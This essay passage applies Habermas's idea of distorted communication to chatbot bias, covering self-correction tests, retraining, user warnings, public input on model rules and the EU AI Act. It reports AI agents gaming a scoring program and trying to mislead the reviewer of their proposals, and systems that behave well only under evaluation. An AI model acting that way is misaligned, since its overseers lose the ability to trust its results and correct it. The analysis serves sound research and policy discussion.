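Gross unintentionally illustrates the danger. He ends his article by saying that scholars who apply Habermas's theory without testing it are victims of a form of systematically distorted communication. His example is an article on scientific controversies by Nathan Crick and Joseph Gabriel, which he otherwise praises. Crick and Gabriel may simply have been more interested in the controversies than in the theory. Gross diagnoses them without being asked and gives no evidence that they deceived themselves about their aims.

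Habermas answered Gadamer's doubt about tradition by arguing that "authority and knowledge do not converge". People acquire knowledge within a tradition, but when they reflect on it they can reject norms they once accepted. He thought this required a standard beyond the tradition, and later looked for one in what speakers must presuppose whenever they argue. Cooke explains that, for Habermas, these presuppositions give people a basis for criticising their local ways of justifying things. A critic who relies on them holds people only to what they already suppose. That is a good answer to whether criticism is possible, but it does not give anyone the right to treat other people as patients.

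Habermas addressed that problem in a new introduction to his book *Theory and Practice*, published in 1971. He distinguished three tasks that political movements had tended to run together. First, theorists develop claims about society, which are tested by scientific argument. Second, groups of people apply those claims to their own situation, and the test is whether they freely recognise themselves in the description. Third, people decide on political action, and only those who would bear the risks can make that decision. Habermas rejected the much larger role that the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács had given the Communist Party, as the body that knew what the workers would think if they understood their position. He granted that people who set out to enlighten others inevitably claim to know better, but he regarded their superiority as a fiction that the process must correct, and he held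 that everyone involved must count as a participant.

This protects people from the self-appointed doctor, but if a group can refute the critic's account by rejecting it, a deeply self-deceived group can refute a true account. If the critic may instead dismiss the rejection as resistance, the group's equality with the critic means little. Habermas's answer depends on what happens over a longer period, as it does with patients, but a political movement may have to act before that period is over.

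The therapeutic model also has little to offer when someone profits from the deception. Hans Joachim Giegel, whose objection Habermas discussed in the same introduction, pointed out that a patient wants the analyst to free her from a compulsion, whereas a ruling class will see any such attempt as a threat to its position. The directors of Paul's bank would be unlikely to welcome a conversation that might cost them sales. Habermas conceded that the therapeutic conversation can be a model only for how a group enlightens itself, and that the group has to act strategically towards opponents who refuse to talk.

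Thomas McCarthy, Habermas's friend and translator, made what Gross considers the best case against the analogy. Patients suffer, and an analyst must not relieve their suffering too early, because it keeps them in treatment. They resist the truth and work through their resistance over years, with the help of transference. McCarthy found no precise equivalent of any of this in society. The doctors in Gross's third case, for example, didn't suffer. They had enjoyed a free holiday and felt fine, while their patients bore the consequences of unsuitable prescriptions. People who don't suffer from their self-deception have no reason to seek a cure.

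Habermas did not give up the analogy. In a 1986 interview that Gross quotes, he said the wish to be free of relations "which repress you without necessity" belongs to the structure of human societies and isn't just a value some people happen to hold. This wish may explain why oppressed people revolt, but it gives the doctors no motive, because the relation in question doesn't oppress them.

To fill the gap left by transference, Gross suggests that people can transfer their hopes and fears to leaders who, like an analyst, have authority without being authoritarian. This is surprising in an article whose first case is Nazi Germany. An analyst is supposed to work towards the patient no longer needing him, whereas political leaders usually benefit from their followers' attachment. The suggestion would need some equivalent of the end of treatment, such as elections that the leader can lose.

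### Fragmented consciousness

In the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas relied much less on the critic who corrects false beliefs, partly because of the history of his own school. In the closing section, *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, he recalls how the Frankfurt School of the 1930s examined the philosophy and art of the bourgeois era. Its members tried to separate what was true in ideals such as reason and happiness from the way those ideals excused existing conditions. He argues that they could do so only because they still trusted a Marxist philosophy of history, which he no longer did.

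Habermas also thought that the target of critique had changed. An ideology in the old sense is a comprehensive picture of the world, which can conceal a falsehood. He argued that such pictures could no longer form because modern culture has divided into science, morality and law, and art, each with its own experts. In his account, "fragmented consciousness" has replaced false consciousness, and people have scraps of expert knowledge that they cannot combine into a view of their own situation. A client of the bank may know a little about inflation from the news and a little about risk from a form she once signed, and still not know how the bank makes money from her. She holds no false doctrine that a critic could refute or a therapist could trace to its source.

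The harm now comes mainly from the way society is organised. Habermas calls the shared background of culture, relationships and language in which people reach understandings the "lifeworld". Systems, chiefly the economy and the state administration, coordinate people through money and power instead. This saves a lot of effort, since a baker and a customer need to agree only on a price. The damage begins where money and power displace understanding in activities that depend on it, such as passing on a culture or bringing up children. Habermas calls this the colonization of the lifeworld. Paul's bonus is not a clear case, because selling funds is a part of economic life where people expect strategic action. It would be much closer if the bank paid a school to have Paul teach children about saving.

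McCarthy's introduction to the first volume gives an example in which nobody needs to deceive anyone. A welfare office has to fit a person's illness or old age into legal categories, and it usually compensates her with money. The claimant needs the help, but to get it she has to redescribe her life in terms that suit the office, and the procedure can weaken the family and community ties it was meant to support. A psychoanalyst could not help her, because she has repressed nothing.

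Habermas still allows for self-deception in this theory. He writes that people can get caught in contradictions because "deception and self-deception can gain objective power" in an everyday life that depends on accepting claims as valid. One person's insight can't remove a deception that a whole set of routines has come to depend on. In McCarthy's summary, Habermas looks for the remedy in institutions that limit the economy and the administration and subject them to decisions that people reach in unconstrained discussion. The most important of these is a public sphere in which citizens can discuss questions that concern them all. He thinks the demand for such limits now comes from the environmental, peace and women's movements, among others, rather than from a single class. These movements often defend a way of life, whereas older movements fought over the distribution of wealth.

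The new theory does not treat individuals as patients, but it can still exclude them from judging what is wrong. Jütten (2011), in *The Colonization Thesis*, objects that Habermas explains how colonization happens but not what is wrong with it from the point of view of the people who live through it. Jütten cites Cooke's warning that critics drift into ethical authoritarianism unless the validity of their claims depends on the reasoning of the people concerned. This is close to Gadamer's worry about the analyst, except that the critic is now an expert on systems. Jütten thinks Habermas's theory can answer the objection by specifying what people may rightly expect of one another at work or in a welfare office.

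After 1981, Habermas moved from diagnosing social ills to justifying moral and legal norms, which led to his book on law and democracy, *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). According to Jütten, he withdrew his claim that welfare law was the model case of the damage, because he no longer thought such regulation had to be harmful. He kept the general diagnosis, and after the financial crisis he said that "the whole program of subordinating the lifeworld to the imperatives of the market" needed scrutiny.

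### Critique and power

People who profit from the market's reach will usually oppose creating an institution that limits it. Gross takes up this problem at the end of his account of critique, which he defines as scrutinizing other people's deepest convictions while provisionally stepping back from one's own. He thinks critique can at most free people from particular illusions, because the belief that one is free of all illusions is also an illusion.

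Gross knows that people who criticise one another can still agree on a mistake, so he adds an idea from Habermas's later work on truth. Beliefs have to prove themselves in action as well as in argument, because the world doesn't depend on us and is the same for everyone. Gross thinks that doctors feel deeply uncomfortable when their prescribing conflicts with their professional ethics. But most of the doctors who took the free trips hadn't noticed any change in their prescribing, so they won't feel this discomfort unless someone shows them the prescription records.

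Gross also thinks that logic is too weak to change people permanently, and that critics need to appeal to emotion and character. He imagines Klemperer turning the pharmacist's friendship into compassion for him, and then for all of Hitler's Jewish victims. But Klemperer would presumably have had to tell her that he was one of those victims while he was on the run without papers. That would have been extremely dangerous under the regime that had taught her to fear Jews.

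For Gross, the targets of critique are the social, political and economic conditions that support the distortion. Critique can expose these conditions, which he regards as a prerequisite for change, but only political action can alter them. Under a totalitarian regime this means force, and the Nazis had to be overthrown. In a democracy, citizens can organise, lobby, protest and vote. He expects resistance at least as stubborn as the worst neurosis. He warns that without a redistribution of power, the distorted communication will either continue, as with drug promotion, or disappear while its causes remain, as he believes has happened with sexist language. He overstates how far sexist language has disappeared, but a distortion could disappear while its causes remain. Paul, for example, might come to see, after long and patient conversations, that he has been selling his clients the wrong fund.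 If the bonus stayed in place, the bank could hire another adviser who believed in the fund as sincerely as Paul once did.

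## What would that remedy require for a trained model?

The bank's client can get a correction from the chatbot far more easily than from Paul. If she writes that it seems to favour the bank's own fund and asks it to look again, it may apologise and recommend the cheaper one. ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations as soon as someone prompted it to reconsider. But the next client will probably get the same slanted advice she first got.

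### Arguing with the model

The model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so the client's objection is only text that the model processes along with her later questions. It can influence the rest of that conversation, but nothing beyond it unless the chatbot stores notes about her. Such notes might improve the advice she gets next month, but her sister would still get the old advice. The objection could also reach the developers, for example as a thumbs-down rating, and they could use it to train a later version, though the developers would then be the ones changing the model.

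Even within a conversation, models often leave their own mistakes standing when nobody objects. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open models of a kind that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Each model met the same mistake in two positions. For example, the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model could then continue. Tsui measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer and defined

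blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

A model that recovers from 80% of users' mistakes and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, scored 41.4%.

This resembles the exception that doctors in training made for themselves when surveyed about gifts, but Tsui found a more ordinary cause. Developers tune models on example answers, and the median example in the ordinary datasets contains no word that marks a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% without any training. The models could already make the correction and had no resistance to overcome, whereas Paul would use a pause to find another argument for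 the fund.

The planted mistakes have right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could notice a slant in its advice. Models can also correct fewer of their own mistakes than the blind spot suggests. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. If the bank's chatbot has no information it can put into words about its preference for the fund, prompting it to wait won't help.

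Habermas expected insight to bring new memories and a change in behaviour, as it did for Clara, not just an admission. The chatbot's admission may draw only on what its training text says about biased chatbots, since models' forecasts about themselves were no better than their forecasts about AI in general. The change in the chatbot's behaviour also ends with the conversation, so the analysis would have to start from scratch in each new one.

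Monti, the philosopher who applies Habermas to chatbots, thinks the difference is instead that chatbots cannot question and revise the guidelines they operate under. He grants that they correct mistakes and change their style when users object. But developers impose the guidelines and often don't disclose them. If developers ban a word, for example, he thinks a chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban. He overstates this, because a chatbot can produce a good argument against one of its own rules, although the argument doesn't change the rule.

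The bank could make reconsideration routine by adding a line to the system message telling the chatbot to check every recommendation for favouritism. The line would apply to all clients for as long as the bank kept it there. It would work only if the chatbot could detect the favouritism, and someone at the bank would first have to suspect it.

### Retraining

Developers who suspect a bias can test for it without asking the model whether it is biased. For the bank's chatbot, they could describe two funds and a client, record the recommendation, then swap the funds' names and ask again. Suppose the chatbot recommends the fund with lower charges in 85% of cases when that fund has the bank's name and in 55% when it has a rival's. Changing only the name then changes the recommendation rate by 30 percentage points.

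Once developers can measure a bias, they can try to train it away. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this work to AI agents. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and social bias (letting a person's demographic group drive what the model writes).

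For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

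A model that holds to the truth in 40% of cases before training and 55% afterwards has closed 25% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed the whole gap on one test and none on three others would score 0, while one that closed a quarter of the gap on all four would score 25%. Using several tests matters because agents that worked on a single test found methods that did not carry over to others.

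The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of one, three and five turns in which an auditing program tried to provoke the failure, and the retrained models did better in almost every case.

A failure can be reduced and still be common. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another. At those rates, a model that gives in to 60% of mistaken users would still give in to more than 40%. An early experiment on a stronger model went better. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a combined audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

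For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and the rules forbade agents to use answers from a stronger model. So the correction drew on the model's own answers, a little as Clara's cure drew on her own memories, but the agents chose which answers to keep. Chen and colleagues also point to research in which training a model to be consistent reinforced its existing bad tendencies.

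The agents themselves cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In most of these cases, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. One wrote that it could defend a forbidden kind of training data "as a generic pressure pattern". Such a plan comes close to manipulation in Habermas's sense, and these agents were tools for correcting other models. The monitoring program caught these attempts, and none became a reported method.

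Retraining can only fix failures that someone has thought to measure. Nobody publishes a standard test for favouring one bank's fund, and a developer who never swaps the banks' names won't learn that such a test is needed. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive further training for other purposes. They checked for harm to the model's abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

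In Habermas's terms, all this is technical control rather than critique, because developers adjust the causes of the model's behaviour without giving it a reason that it could accept or reject. A drug that ended Clara's tiredness would take away her chance to understand herself, but a model that doesn't deceive itself has no such chance to lose. There is little evidence that models deceive themselves, so control seems the right way to treat them.

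Developers' control of a model can go wrong even if the model is not a subject. If they reward the chatbot for calling itself impartial, it may learn to say so without becoming impartial. They should therefore score what it recommends and give little weight to how it describes itself.

The people who use the model are subjects, whether or not the model is one. A developer who retrains a chatbot changes what it tells all of them about funds or politics without giving any of them a reason. The developer also has to decide what an unslanted answer would be, and users may reasonably disagree with that decision.

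### Warning the users

Telling users about a slant would respect their judgement, because they could then discount the advice or go elsewhere. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) studied 2,582 people who wrote about public issues while a program offered biased completions of their sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. As in the earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues about social media, participants' attitudes moved towards the program's position, and most did not notice that the suggestions were biased.

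The researchers also tried warning participants beforehand and debriefing them afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. This surprised them because both measures can protect people against misinformation. One possible reason is that a reader can reject the claim in a false news story, while someone who accepts a suggested phrase has written it into her own argument. A general warning also leaves out the direction and size of the bias. A client who reads that the chatbot "may be biased" can't tell whether to give its praise of the fund slightly less weight or disregard it.

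In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI were only slightly harder to sway, and Cheng and colleagues found that a notice saying a reply comes from an AI does not reduce its influence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm Jones Walker objects in *Label Me This* (2026) that a label tells people how a text was made, but not whether it is true or who will answer for it if it's wrong. The bank's client already knows she is talking to a chatbot. She would learn more from a notice that it recommends the bank's funds 30 points more often than identical funds from rivals, though that notice might not reduce the chatbot's influence either.

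There is some evidence about what people do when they know in more detail how AI text misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs were AI-assisted. With AI help, writers came across as more opinionated, competent, positive and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the distortions. That need not be irrational or self-deceived, since someone may accept sounding a little overconfident in return for a better paragraph.

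The same study shows why developers may hesitate to correct such a distortion. Reward models that Röttger and colleagues trained on their data reduced the distortions writers objected to, but users then accepted the text less often. Further experiments with 8,798 readers found that people trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that AI text that distorted more was also more persuasive. A company that tunes its model on what users accept will therefore tend to bring the distortion back, giving each writer a paragraph he prefers but leaving readers with a wrong picture of what the public thinks.

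### Asking the public

If individual choices reward a distortion that people object to on reflection, developers could ask people to decide together what a model should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, built on a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and developers then train it on the results.

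Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The company reported that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, and that the two models were about equally capable. In 2025 OpenAI compared the judgements of about 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec and changed some passages where the two differed.

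Habermas would ask for more than this. In a passage that Monti quotes, he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone could agree to it when arguing about it together. He adds that justifying a norm requires a real discussion, not a thought experiment in one person's head, so a company couldn't do it by working out alone what everyone would accept.

On the platform Anthropic used, participants could agree or disagree with a statement but not reply to it. The procedure therefore collected existing opinions, and nobody had to defend one to someone it would harm. Anthropic's staff decided which statements to merge and how to turn them into training instructions. People outside the United States had no vote, though many of them use such models. The procedure was still a step towards participation, because the developers gave up some control over the content of the rules and published the result.

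A further problem is that a learned bias appears in a model's answers, not in its rules. Participants could unanimously demand impartial financial advice and still get a chatbot that favours the bank. To address this, developers would have to show people audit results and let them argue about which slants are acceptable.

The people a model talks about also need a place in the discussion. Speakers of African American English have more at stake in a model's prejudice against their dialect than most of its users do, and a majority that shares the prejudice might see nothing to correct, so a vote could confirm it. In a discussion of the kind Habermas describes, those who hold the prejudice would have to give reasons for it to the people it affects. They might still not change their minds, and the discussion would also have to stay open, since every new version of a model may bring biases that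 nobody has discussed.

Monti suggests a more modest improvement that developers could make without assembling anyone. A chatbot could show which sources in its training text most influenced a statement. The bank's client might then see that the praise of the fund came from articles the bank had paid for. Monti thinks such explanations would at least treat the user as someone who is owed reasons, though they would not make the chatbot a partner in discussion.

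### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Companies that profit from a slant may refuse to discuss it. Habermas accepted that people have to act strategically towards opponents who won't talk, and a legal ban backed by fines is one way to do so. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

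The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and intended distortion. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the wording about effect.

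The phrase "purposefully manipulative" is awkward because it seems to require a person with a purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* resolve this by focusing on the technique rather than anyone's state of mind. A technique qualifies if someone designed it to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it "objectively" aims at this. The Commission writes that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It gives two examples, both familiar from the study of learned bias: a system may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contain many instances of them, or from human feedback that rewards them.

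The objective may even belong to "the system itself within the implicit objectives it may pursue". On this reading, authorities don't have to decide whether the bank's chatbot is like Ruth or like Paul. But the guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and a court could take the word "purposefully" more literally.

Even on the Commission's reading, some unintended manipulation falls outside the ban. If manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the system does not count as using a manipulative technique, provided the company took suitable precautions against significant harm. The guidelines make a similar allowance for false statements that a model makes up, if the company has told users about the problem and built in safeguards. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, adds that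 it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee or control.

A company would find it hard to excuse flattery in this way, because any developer can now read about the GPT-4o episode and the research on raters. A slant towards one bank's fund is harder to foresee, but the company chose the training text, so it would have trouble calling the slant an outside factor. In practice, the exceptions turn the ban into something like a duty of care, under which the company has to look for likely distortions and reduce those it finds.

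The bank's client would also have to show significant harm, which can include financial loss. Suppose she invests €50,000 for 20 years in the bank's fund, which charges 1.5% a year, when a cheaper fund charges 0.5%. If both funds grow by 5% a year before charges, she earns 3.5% a year instead of 4.5% and ends up with about €99,500 instead of €120,600. A loss of about €21,000 might well count as significant. If she invested €1,000, she would lose about €420 and probably have no case, though authorities also consider how many people a system affects.

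Accurate advice can also break the rules. The Commission recommends EU consumer law as a guide to what distorts a decision, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that correct information may mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's choice. The health-plan summary with the phrase "just $8,900" in the test by Giannouris and colleagues could therefore count as misleading even though the figure is correct.

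Political slant will usually fall outside the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of political targeting based on automated profiling, which could significantly affect citizens without causing what the Act counts as significant harm. A writing assistant that moves thousands of people towards one side of the death penalty debate has probably not done any of them harm that an authority could identify. For Habermas this is a serious gap, because he most wants institutions to protect citizens' discussion of common questions.

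Intention matters again when authorities set a fine, because the Act's criteria include whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. Ruth's employer would then pay a larger fine than Paul's, if the authorities could tell the two cases apart.

Any affected person may complain to the national authority that supervises the market. But a single client can rarely prove a slant, because it shows only over many conversations, so the authority would have to run tests like the one that swaps the funds' names. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the evaluation ends. To guard against that, the authority would also need a sample of the advice that the bank's clients received.
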